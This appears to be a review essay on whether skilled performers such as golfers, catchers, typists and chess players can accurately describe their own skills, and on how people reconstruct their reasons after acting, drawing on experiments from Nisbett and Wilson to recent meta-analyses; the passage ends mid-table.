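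The number of putts a golfer needs to hole three in a row can double when the golfer's success rate falls by only about a quarter. If a golfer holes each putt with probability *p*, and one putt has no effect on the next, holing three in a row takes (1 + *p* + *p*²)/*p*³ putts on average, which is 6.4 for someone who holes 70% of them and 12.7 for someone who holes 52%. That drop would still be a large loss from five minutes of description, but the measure is noisy because a single unlucky miss sends a golfer back to the beginning.

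In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* (2009), Anderson said that the skilled golfers had fallen to the level of novices, but the "novices" were the golfers with six years' experience. The skilled golfers weren't experts either, as par for nine holes is usually about 36. Anderson was unsure whether top professionals such as Tiger Woods would be similarly affected, because people with long practice at articulating what they perceive seem not to be affected by overshadowing. He also suggested that golf teachers might be harming their own skill, which is odd given this exception, since few people have had more practice at describing a golf stroke.

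Flegal and Anderson offered two explanations of their result. One is that describing a skill engages declarative memory, which temporarily interferes with procedural memory, and better golfers depend more on procedural memory. The other is that the golfers keep attending to the parts of the stroke they have just described, so they try to consciously control movements that work better when automatic.

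### Learning with many errors or few

If words disrupt procedural memory, describing a skill should do the most harm to people who rely most on procedural memory. Chauvel and colleagues tested this with 80 people who had never played golf. Their study drew on earlier research showing that people who miss a lot try out ideas about what they are doing wrong, and so build up knowledge they can state, while people who rarely miss have less reason to do this. In one of the earlier experiments, people who had learned with many errors putted worse when they also had to count tones, but people who had learned with few errors did not.

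Half of the novices started 25 cm from the hole, moved back in stages to 100 cm, and holed 87% of their putts. The other half started at 225 cm, moved in to 150 cm, and holed 50%. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing down everything they had attended to, while the rest did word-search puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 cm, a distance new to them all. The table gives the average number of putts holed out of 40.

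| | Last practice distance | New distance (125 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors, described | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Few errors, puzzles | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Many errors, described | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Many errors, puzzles | 24.8 | 30.5 |

The last two groups had moved closer to the hole, so they should have improved. Those who did puzzles gained more than five putts, while the describers gained only 2.5, which was not statistically significant. Among people who had learned with few errors, the describers did slightly worse than the others, but Chauvel and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance.

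This counts against the theory that words disrupt procedural memory, because the people who relied more on procedural memory were the ones who showed no detectable harm. Chauvel and colleagues later suggested that describing a skill distorts declarative knowledge and leaves procedural knowledge alone. On this account, the high-error learners garbled their own rules by describing them, then kept putting by those rules. A 2001 table tennis experiment by Liao and Masters fits this idea. Telling players *not* to think about the rules for hitting topspin, which tends to bring the rules to mind, hurt those who had learned from instructions but not those who had learned from an analogy. But the idea doesn't easily explain why Flegal and Anderson's better golfers got worse, since they should have relied on procedural knowledge more than anyone else in either golf experiment.

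Researchers can easily return to the original expectation. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the golf experiment, later mistakenly reversed its finding when they summarised it, reporting harm to novices who had learned in the way that favours procedural knowledge.

However, the difference between the two kinds of learner may not be real. To compare them directly, Chauvel and colleagues used each person's practice scores to predict how they would do at 125 cm. Describers fell 6% short of the prediction and the others beat it by 2%, a marginally significant difference (*p* = .07). The size of this difference did not detectably depend on how people had learned. The high-error describers had also happened to be 1.5 putts ahead of the other high-error learners at the last practice distance, which accounts for nearly half of the difference between their gains. The experiment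 therefore does not support the procedural theory and is only weak evidence for the opposite theory.

Rhoads (2019), in *Distinguishing the effects of verbalizing a skill on performance and learning*, found no effect of describing a motor skill on performance, either immediately or after a delay. The participants included novices and skilled performers. Rhoads suggested that they may have had too little declarative knowledge for describing the skill to do any harm. This could be right, but Rhoads, like Chauvel and colleagues, offered the explanation after seeing the results. A better test would measure people's declarative knowledge first and use it to predict whose performance will suffer when they describe the skill.

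### Attending to a stroke while making it

The golfers in these experiments had finished putting before they described it. Attending to a movement while making it is different, and need not involve words. The main theory about this kind of attention is *reinvestment*. The psychologist Rich Masters proposed that performers under pressure become self-conscious and start using rules to control movements that no longer need them. In his account, a movement that had run as one unit breaks up into the separate steps a beginner would use, which adds a chance of error at each join between steps. This is close to McDowell's suggestion about Knoblauch.

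In an influential 2002 experiment, Sian Beilock and colleagues tested golfers with handicaps below 8, meaning they could be expected to take fewer than about 8 strokes over par. The golfers putted worse when they attended to the exact moment the club finished its follow-through than when they listened for tones. In 2004, Rob Gray had expert baseball players say whether the bat was moving up or down when they heard a tone. Their swings became more variable, and the timing of the parts of the swing changed. Novices in these experiments performed no worse when they attended to their movements, and some performed better.

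These tasks are peculiar. A golfer waiting for the follow-through to end is attending to something that can't affect the putt, because it happens after the ball has gone. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson point out in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that experimenters chose what people had to attend to in the studies that found interference. None of the experimenters recorded what the performers were thinking and compared it with their thoughts during normal play.

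Toner and Moran, in *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, tried something closer to what golfers really do. They asked 14 expert golfers, with an average handicap of 2.6, to take 20 putts of 2.5 metres normally and another 20 while correcting a flaw in their own stroke. A motion-tracking system recorded the club's position more than 200 times a second. Toner and Moran expected the corrections to make the golfers putt worse, but they putted as well as before, though the timing and consistency of their strokes changed. In a second experiment, correcting the stroke again did not harm the golfers' results, although it made their strokes less consistent. Paying attention to the stroke without trying to change it did make them putt worse.

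If conscious control harms performance, it is strange that watching a stroke hurt golfers' results and correcting it did not, because changing a stroke takes more control than watching it. Perhaps a golfer who is correcting something still has a goal to aim at, while one who is only watching does not. The experiments don't fit Dreyfus's view that monitoring reduces an expert to competence at best, since the golfers who corrected their strokes got no worse results. They also don't fit the view that experts can safely attend to whatever they like.

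The change in timing is as important as the score to anyone who wants a faithful report, because a self-explanation may be about when a golfer began the downswing or when a cyclist began to turn. If attending to the movement alters its timing, the person can report the altered timing accurately and still misrepresent what they normally do. Whether the ball went in would not reveal this.

### What the pooled studies show

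A much larger body of research compares an *internal focus*, where people attend to their own body, such as their arms in a golf swing, with an *external focus*, where they attend to the effect they are trying to produce, such as the movement of the club. Gabriele Wulf and colleagues began this research in 1998 with learners on a ski simulator, who learned better when told to focus on its wheels than when told to focus on their feet. Describing one's own movements while making them requires an internal focus. If an internal focus reliably makes people perform worse, then giving such descriptions should worsen the performance being described in almost any skill.

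For two decades, the evidence seemed to show that describing a skill changes it. Chua and colleagues pooled the studies in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021) and concluded that an external focus is better at every age and skill level. They estimated the advantage at 0.26 standard deviations for immediate performance and 0.58 for later retention tests.

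McKay, Corson and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Reporting bias, not external Focus* (2024) and reached a very different conclusion. They fitted 36 statistical models, which made different assumptions about whether there was an effect, whether it varied between studies, and how unfavourable results might have gone unreported. They averaged the models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The advantage for immediate performance fell to 0.01, and the evidence of publication bias was overwhelming. For retention the estimate was 0.15, with a range from −0.17 to 0.74, so the effect could be a large benefit or a small harm. None of the studies had registered its plans in advance.

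McKay and colleagues did not rule out that what people attend to sometimes matters. The effects varied widely from study to study, for reasons nobody has identified. If that variation is real, an internal focus may be better in nearly as many situations as an external one. They also accept that they may have overcorrected for the missing results.

Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, found that the average advantage of an external focus held up in their own tests of how far the data could be distorted. However, all their prediction intervals, which show where the result of a new study would probably fall, included zero. A 2023 meta-analysis of studies on athletes, *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance*, found no significant difference between the two kinds of focus, but this finding was based on only four studies.

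Research on reinvestment, the inclination to monitor and control one's own movements, is similarly mixed. *A meta-analysis of the association between movement specific reinvestment and motor performance*, published online in 2023, combined 410 results from 29 studies that measured this inclination with a questionnaire. Overall, people with a stronger inclination performed no worse. They did perform worse under psychological pressure, in tasks that involved handling objects, and when the researchers measured speed. These are correlations, and people may start to watch themselves because they often fumble under pressure.

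There is little basis for a general rule that attending to one's body spoils a movement. The harm that Beilock, Gray, and Toner and Moran found may be real for the tasks they used, but their experiments were small, and unfavourable results in their field have often gone unpublished.

### Saying what one thinks and saying why

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed a method of studying thought that asks much less of the performer. People *think aloud*, which means that they keep talking while they do a task and say whatever is on their minds. Ericsson and Simon divided such reports into levels, which Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015), in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, explain as follows:

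- Level 1 is saying inner speech out loud. The thought is already in words.
- Level 2 is putting into words something that was not verbal, such as a sight or a movement, but only if the person is already attending to it. A golfer might say that there is a ridge in the middle of the green.
- Level 3 is explaining one's thoughts or motives, such as why one chose a particular club.

Ericsson and Simon predicted that reports at the first two levels would not change the course of thinking, because they add only the work of speaking. Explaining may change it, because the speaker may have to look for information she would otherwise have ignored.

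Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in 2011 with a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Voicing thoughts did not reliably change how accurately people performed, although it could make them take longer. Explaining thoughts did change performance, and it generally made it better. Most of the tasks were intellectual ones, and having to give a reason for each step probably makes people think harder about it. (Language models, too, often do better when they reason in words, though on some tasks they do worse.)

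Reactivity includes improvements in performance as well as losses. If a student solves a puzzle only because she had to justify each step, her explanation may describe that solution accurately, but it doesn't show how she solves puzzles when she doesn't have to justify her steps.

Ericsson and Simon's levels also help explain overshadowing. People in the replication were told to describe all of the robber's facial features and keep going for the full five minutes, with a reminder after three. Chauvel and colleagues told their novices to think about each of the 160 putts. Instructions like these push people well beyond what they would have noticed or remembered unprompted, so evidence that such descriptions do harm doesn't count against simply asking people to say what is on their minds.

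Whitehead and colleagues tested whether thinking aloud is also harmless in a motor skill. They divided 30 skilled golfers and 30 novices into groups that voiced their thoughts, explained them or putted without being told to talk. The talkers spoke before and after each stroke but not during it. The researchers expected explaining to hurt the skilled golfers' putting, as reinvestment theory implies. The table gives the average number of putts holed, out of 30 attempts from 3 metres.

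| | No talking | Voiced thoughts | Explained thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 9.4 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Novice | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The groups that talked did better at both levels of skill, though not by a statistically significant margin. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss. Whitehead and colleagues counted only the putts holed and did not measure the golfers' timing, which may have changed as it did in Toner and Moran's experiments.

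Explaining their putts did not harm the skilled golfers, perhaps partly because they could do so at length without dwelling on technique. Golfers who had to explain themselves produced nearly three times as many words as those who did not, but the skilled ones mostly spoke of their plans and how the last putt had gone. They mentioned technique about three times each over the 30 putts, compared with about nine times for the novices who explained themselves.

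Arsal and colleagues used thinking aloud to test whether skilled golfers think less than unskilled ones, as they should if their putting has become automatic. They studied 26 golfers with an average handicap of about 4 and 26 with an average of about 23. The better golfers voiced more thoughts, and both groups voiced more on long putts than on short ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke. These results are evidence against the idea that thought disappears as skill develops. But the golfers may have been thinking about where to aim while making the stroke automatically, which an account like Dreyfus's could accommodate more easily if it applied only to the movement.

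In a second study, Whitehead and colleagues had experienced golfers explain their thoughts aloud over six holes, then interviewed them 10 minutes, a day and two days later. Only 38% to 41% of the factors they said had influenced their decisions were the same in the interviews as on the course. The golfers had evidently forgotten some things and perhaps added others. But the reports on the course weren't necessarily more faithful, because having to explain each shot may have given the golfers reasons they would not otherwise have had.

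### Which reports disturb which skills

Describing an act after performing it can still change the next performance, and it can change the memory that later descriptions draw on. A golfer who describes her putting in detail between holes may therefore putt worse for the rest of the round, although Flegal and Anderson's striking result needs a large replication like the one done for the bank-robber experiment. The risk is probably greatest for people who have become good at something without learning to talk about it, like the amateur wine drinkers and the recreational fencers, and lower for experienced coaches.

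The risk of describing a skill while performing it depends on whether the performer has to attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Saying what one is already thinking seems safe in skills that leave time for it, such as chess or golf. Tracking a part of one's own movement is riskier for skilled performers, even if they say nothing about it. Whitehead and colleagues' golfers could stop talking for the second or so that a putt takes, but a cyclist describing her steering in the middle of a bend would have to talk while she steers. We therefore can't tell from their results whether she could do this without steering differently.

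Having to explain oneself is most likely to change skills that depend heavily on thinking. A chess player who must justify every move may play better than usual, and her reasons will then explain that better play rather than how she usually plays.

Because describing a skill may change it, an experimenter who wants to compare a cyclist's explanation with a counterfactual test should run the test before asking for the explanation. After saying that she watches the inside edge of the lane, the cyclist may start watching it.

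## What skilled people get wrong about their own performance

For a few skills, researchers have worked out what people respond to and have also asked performers about it. Many of the performers' answers are wrong, including some they were very confident about.

### Where batters and catchers look

Coaches tell cricket batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and according to Bermúdez's *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, expert batters seem to believe that they do. A fast ball takes about half a second to arrive. In 2000, Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded the eye movements of a professional batsman, a successful amateur and a weak club player. The University of Sussex's *Scientists Discover How Batsmen Hit The Fast Ones* (2000) explains that within 200 milliseconds of the ball leaving the bowler's hand, the batsman was looking where he expected it to bounce. He kept his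 eyes there until the ball arrived, followed it briefly after the bounce, and lost sight of it again near the end of its flight. The better batsmen looked ahead sooner.

Bermúdez doubts that this makes the best players confabulators. He cites a 2013 study in which Mann and colleagues compared club players with batters who had some of the best records in the game's history. The elite batters looked ahead to the bounce too, but then looked ahead again, to where the bat would meet the ball. This let them see the ball as they hit it much more reliably than the club players did. They also turned their heads with the ball all the way. Bermúdez concludes that these batters do keep their eyes on the ball, in the sense that it never leaves their field of view. He says the maxim is an instruction for lesser players, so their failure to follow it doesn't make it a false description.

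That is fair to the maxim, but a club player who says "I watched it all the way" has still made a false report, and so has an elite batter if he means that he looked straight at the ball throughout. We can't tell how many batters would say this, because Bermúdez compares the eye recordings with a popular maxim, not with reports from the recorded batters.

Catching allows a closer comparison. When a ball comes straight towards a fielder, she has to decide whether to stay, run forwards or run back. The relevant measure is her angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal she has to look to see the ball. If the ball is going to reach her at eye level, this angle rises throughout the flight, even while the ball is coming down.

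To see why, ignore air resistance and suppose that the ball starts at eye height, approaches at horizontal speed *v* and arrives after *T* seconds. At time *t*, its height above her eye is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle:

tan *α* = *gt*/2*v*

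The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate until the ball arrives, while the angle rises more and more slowly. The angle rises and then falls if the ball is going to fall short, and rises faster and faster if it is going overhead. Fielders run at whatever speed keeps the angle rising more and more slowly. A fielder running forwards speeds up if the angle starts to fall and slows down if it starts to rise too fast.

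Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, investigated whether people know that they use the angle of their gaze to catch a ball. They first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would decide whether to move for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics graduate student who was working the problem out from first principles and was wrong about how catchers use the angle. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said that they used the highest point of the ball's flight, and would run forwards if it was closer to the thrower than to them. They can't have been doing this, because a catcher's gaze keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes its highest point, so she can't see when it is there, and fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches that point.

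To test whether people know about the angle but don't think to mention it, Reed and colleagues explained it to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls on five different paths. Average accuracy was 98% on the easiest path but 28% for a ball caught at eye level. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident in this wrong answer as in their correct ones, and the skilled players did no better than the rest. Three judges scored the descriptions, and their coefficient of agreement was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect, but the next experiment didn't depend on judges.

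In that experiment, nine students concentrated on their angle of gaze while trying to catch balls thrown from 8 metres, and a camera recorded the angle. After each throw they chose one of seven descriptions of what their gaze had done. On the throw that each student caught closest to eye level, the angle had risen throughout at a decreasing rate. Only one student chose that description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had gone up and then dropped dramatically at the last moment.

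The six were not far wrong, since the angle rises very slowly towards the end. Reed and colleagues reply that the change can't have been too small to detect, because catchers in an earlier experiment were still controlling the angle when it was above 50 degrees, well beyond the 35 degrees or so in this one. But this shows only that the catchers' visual systems could detect the change, and the catchers themselves may not have been able to notice it. It is harder to explain why the other two reported that the angle dropped.

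Even people's correct answers may not have come from their experience of catching. Someone who assumes that the eyes go up and down with the ball will be right about a ball that falls short. Someone who pictures a ball passing overhead will realise that she must end up looking straight up. Such guesses fail mainly for a ball that arrives at eye level, which is the case most people got wrong. The first assumption can't control their catching, because a fielder who ran so that her angle of gaze rose and then fell would never catch the ball.

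Catchers might instead be controlling another quantity that changes with the angle, and they might be able to describe that one. Reed and colleagues answer that there is no rival theory for balls coming straight towards the catcher, and that theirs accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. They add that anyone who consciously knew of such a closely related quantity could easily work out the angle from it. This last claim is doubtful, because people often miss easy inferences. However, people in the first experiment could mention any cue, and nobody described one that would work.

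### Typists and chess players

Skilled typists also know surprisingly little about the keyboard they use every day, so these gaps in knowledge aren't limited to things most people never think about, like their angle of gaze when catching. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, found that typists' knowledge of where the keys are is incomplete and inaccurate. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes the main experiment, in which 100 people typed an average of 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. Given a picture of a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to fill in the letters, they put an average of only 15 in the right place. When asked about one key at a time, they were right 79% of the time, which is still less accurate than their typing.

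The researchers also had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once these typists were reasonably proficient, they could place about 17 letters. Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, concluded that typists never consciously learn the layout, rather than learning it and gradually forgetting it as they improve. If so, typing doesn't fit the Dreyfus brothers' account, in which learners begin with rules they can state. But these typists were already experts on one keyboard, and a true beginner might learn differently. Logan, for example, had to memorise the keyboard in a typing class as a boy.

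Typists can recover some of their knowledge of where the keys are by typing. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked typists to judge the direction from one letter to another. Those who only imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who typed the two letters first. A typist who types two letters and notices where her fingers went learns about her skill by observing it, as a bystander could.

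Chess players choose their moves deliberately, at least in slow games, so one might expect them to give better reports. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes experiments in which experts looked for the quickest checkmate in a position that contained two. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, but only 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank below them, did.

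The players who had missed the shorter mate said that the smothered mate was the quickest. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of these players found the shorter one. This counterfactual test shows that the familiar mate had kept them from finding the better one, although they believed there was nothing better to find. It still distracted them when it was no longer possible, as they took 78 seconds to solve the altered position, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not seen the original.

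In a further experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters. These players also said they had looked for a shorter mate, but they kept looking at the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter one. Eye movements alone would be weak evidence, because a player can look at one square while thinking about another, but these players also failed to find a mate that equally strong players found easily when the smothered mate was not available. They were probably trying to find a shorter mate, as they said, but searching less widely than they believed.

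Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same bias in players' eye movements. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and gradually stopped attending to it. A player's claim to have looked for a better move is therefore least reliable when her first idea was good.

### How much of a movement people can report

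For simple reaching movements, researchers can estimate how much of the movement a person's report covers. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, review a method in which people reach for a target while watching a cursor that follows their hand. Partway through, the computer starts rotating the cursor's path, for example by 45 degrees, so people miss unless they move their hands to the other side. Before each reach, they name a number on a wheel to report where they plan to aim.

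Suppose the computer rotates the cursor 45 degrees clockwise. After some practice, a woman says she will aim 25 degrees anticlockwise of the target, but her hand goes 43 degrees anticlockwise. The cursor appears only 2 degrees clockwise of the target. Her report accounts for 25 degrees of the change in her movement. The other 18 degrees come from learning that she hasn't reported and probably hasn't noticed.

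If this is right, the 18 degrees should remain when she stops aiming to the side. To check, the experimenter removes the cursor and tells her to reach straight for the target. People in this situation think they are reaching straight ahead, but their hands go about 15 to 25 degrees to one side, on average, after a 45-degree rotation. Her error might be less than 18 degrees, because the unreported learning is strongest in the direction she had been aiming, and she is now aiming 25 degrees away from it.

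One weakness of the method is that anything a person rounds off or forgets to mention counts as unreported learning. Asking people where they will aim may also encourage them to aim somewhere new. However, when the computer rotates the cursor further, people's stated aims move further from the target while the unreported part of the movement stays about the same, which suggests that the method is measuring something real. Researchers can also estimate the deliberate part without asking, by giving people too little time to work out where to aim and comparing these reaches with unhurried ones.

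Tsay and colleagues argue that textbooks underestimate how much people can report. A patient known as H.M., who could not form new lasting memories, got better at drawing in a mirror from one session to the next without remembering that he had done it before. Psychologists took this as evidence that people learn motor skills without conscious knowledge. But H.M. may have worked out a strategy from scratch in each session. When healthy people learn to reach with a mirror-reversed cursor, where they say they are aiming accounts for over 90% of what they learn.

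### Do experts forget what they did?

Tsay and colleagues suggest that people may lose the ability to state a strategy once they have thoroughly memorised it. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr proposed in 2001 that something similar happens to experts, and called it "expertise-induced amnesia". Bermúdez describes a 2002 experiment in which Beilock and colleagues asked novice and expert golfers to list the steps in a typical putt, and later the steps they had taken in the putt they had just made. The experts described a typical putt at greater length than the novices did, but said less about their own last putt. An expert who is asked about a particular putt may therefore fill gaps in her memory with her general knowledge of putting.

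Experts can't report the steps of a putt, and some philosophers and psychologists infer from this that experts control their movements automatically. They reason that when people control an action by thinking about it, they hold the relevant information in working memory, the limited store for whatever they currently have in mind. People can usually report what was in working memory, so the steps of the putt were probably never there.

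Bermúdez objects that the golfers may not have been experts. They were students with at least two years of high-school team golf, or players with a handicap below 8, and he says none of them met Montero's stricter definition. Professionals might remember differently, but his objection gives no reason to think they would remember more than college players. The best reason to think so comes from the cricket study, in which elite batters used their eyes differently from good club players.

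Bermúdez's other objection is stronger. He argues that a skilled performer has to keep her goal in mind throughout, because otherwise distractions would take over her attention. She could do this deliberately and still be unable to list the steps of the movement. In diary and interview studies, professional athletes said they coped with pressure mostly by concentrating harder on the task and putting in more effort. These are also self-reports, but they concern what the athletes were trying to do, which people seem to report fairly well.

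Alternatively, the golfers may have noticed the steps and forgotten them within seconds, or thought them too obvious to mention. We can't tell from a short description which of these happened. The experiment therefore supports the claim that skilled golfers have little to say about the steps of a particular putt, but not the claim that they putt without thinking.

### Predicting a throw before it lands

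In other ways, skill seems to improve people's reports. The basketball player Stephen Curry often turns away before his shot reaches the basket, as if he already knows it will go in. *Can Stephen Curry really know?* (Maurer, Maurer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can make such predictions. Thirty students threw a virtual ball around a post at a target 1,000 times. After the first 150, they had to predict the result of every second throw. On these throws the ball vanished as soon as they released it, and they had 2.5 seconds to say "hit" or "miss".

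A student who usually hits the target can be right most of the time by always saying "hit", so the researchers calculated how often each student would be right by chance. A student who hits 70% of the time and says "hit" 80% of the time would be right by chance 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. If she is actually right 66% of the time, she has gained 4 of the 38 percentage points available above chance, or about 11%. The average gain in the experiment was small, at 6%, but distinguishable from luck, and a few students gained around 20% or more. Students who hit the target more often also predicted better (a correlation of 0.44).

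Predicting seemed to make the students throw worse. They hit the target on 56% of the throws they had to predict and 72% of the others, and those whose hit rate dropped most tended to make the worst predictions. Having to speak may not explain the whole drop, because the students also knew they would not see the results of the throws they predicted and may have tried less hard on them.

The students had all practiced the same amount and were not athletes, so the experiment shows little about what someone like Curry can do. In earlier studies, basketball players predicted their own shots better than chance while wearing goggles that blocked their view after they let go of the ball. But the experimenters worked the goggles by hand, so the players may have glimpsed the ball in flight. Professional players watching videos of other people's shots also predicted the outcome better than chance,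 even before the ball had left the shooter's hand, while coaches and sports journalists needed to see more of the shot.

Typists may also predict their errors. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, Rieger and Bart (2016) asked people how they notice mistakes. Ten-finger typists reported paying less attention to the keyboard and their fingers than self-taught typists did, and relying more on predicting the results of their movements. This fits the throwing experiment, but the evidence is only typists' estimates of their own attention, which nobody checked against their typing.

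A person can predict a miss without being able to explain it. In the virtual game, the speed of the throw and the angle of release together determined the ball's path, so a student could correctly say "miss" without knowing which of the two had been wrong.

### What performers can usually report

Reed and colleagues propose that people can be aware of the goal of an action without being aware of how they control the movement that achieves it. They point out that some patients with brain damage can use visual information to guide precise movements even though they can't report seeing it. Evidence from other patients suggests that different brain areas plan an action and control it from moment to moment.

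This explains people's reports better than the idea that they know the broad outline of what they do but not the fine details. A stated aim of 25 degrees is a fine detail, and people can report it because they chose it. Some catchers were wrong, immediately afterwards, about whether their gaze had ended up rising or falling, which is part of the broad outline. In general, people can report goals they have adopted and plans they have chosen. Skilled people can also report some outcomes before they see them.

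Skilled people are usually much worse at reporting where they looked, when each part of a movement began, and how strongly they responded to a change than at reporting what they were trying to do. The strength of a response is called its *gain*, and an example is how much a fielder speeds up when her angle of gaze starts to fall. The evidence about gaze is direct, but the evidence about gain and timing is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments asked people to estimate either. Still, a fielder who doesn't know that she is responding to the angle can hardly say how strongly she responds to it. A coach can therefore learn something by asking a batter where he was trying to hit the ball, but needs an eye tracker to find out when he stopped looking at it.

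## How people reconstruct their reasons after acting

Many of the people who explained how they judge a thrown ball said they used the highest point of its flight, which they can't have been doing. They seem to have worked out how a person might judge a throw and mistaken this for what they did themselves, rather than saying they didn't know. Psychologists have studied such reconstruction mostly in choices and judgements, where an experimenter can control the real cause more easily than in catching.

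### From an outcome to a reason

Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, suggest that he may have reached this answer without observing anything about how his enjoyment came about. Spelled out, the steps are:

1. He knows the outcome, which is that he enjoyed himself.
2. He has no record of how the company, the music and the food combined to produce his enjoyment.
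3. He asks himself why people enjoy parties, and liking the other guests comes to mind as a likely cause.
4. He checks that his worst enemies weren't there. He remembers the guests clearly, so the answer feels like a memory of why he had a good time.

Nisbett and Wilson explain the fourth step, which is the least obvious, by pointing out that people do have private knowledge of their sensations, intentions and what they are attending to. People easily mistake this for knowledge of the process that led to a response.

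An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 illustrates how people can misidentify what led them to a solution. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have had this image, and it may have helped him, but it doesn't explain why he thought of swinging just then.

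Maier also gave some people a useless hint first by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the moving cord had not. The useless hint looked more like the solution, so it seemed a more likely cause.

Reconstruction is easiest to see in patients whose brain hemispheres can barely communicate because surgeons have cut the main connection between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right, which controls the left hand. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient said it was simple, because you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. The part of the brain that produced this answer had no information about the snow, but the patient didn't hesitate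 or express doubt. These cases show that people can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often people with connected hemispheres do so.

### Stockings and detergents

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly all said no, usually with a worried glance.

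Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that people were used to shopping around and so held off choosing the first things they saw. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have been the cause. If people inspected the stockings one pair at a time from left to right, they may have been influenced by the order of inspection, which happened to match position. People who denied being influenced by position would then have been right, though anyone who thought her pair had a finer knit was still wrong, because the knit was the same in every pair.

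In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson manipulated the cause directly by having 81 students memorise word pairs, some of them chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or that they liked the box.

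Some of these explanations may have been true. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after learning the word pair would have given it without the pair. Even a student who needed the pair may have thought of Tide partly because it was in her mother's kitchen. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the causes they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient, and that participants may have been right to think something else was more important.

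When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But their reports didn't match the actual effects. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, and for one, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pair was estimated to have influenced.

People also made the opposite mistake of blaming things that had no effect. Students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

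Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging which causes are plausible. These explanations should be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice and remember, and when few other causes are plausible. For example, a man who has just been hit by a stranger will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. But Nisbett and Wilson held that even accurate reports come from beliefs about causes.

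### Asking people who weren't there

If participants rely on general beliefs, people who share those beliefs should be able to give the same explanations without taking part. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in the job-applicant experiment. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

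The table shows how closely participants' average reports matched the observers' guesses and the real effects. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
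| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

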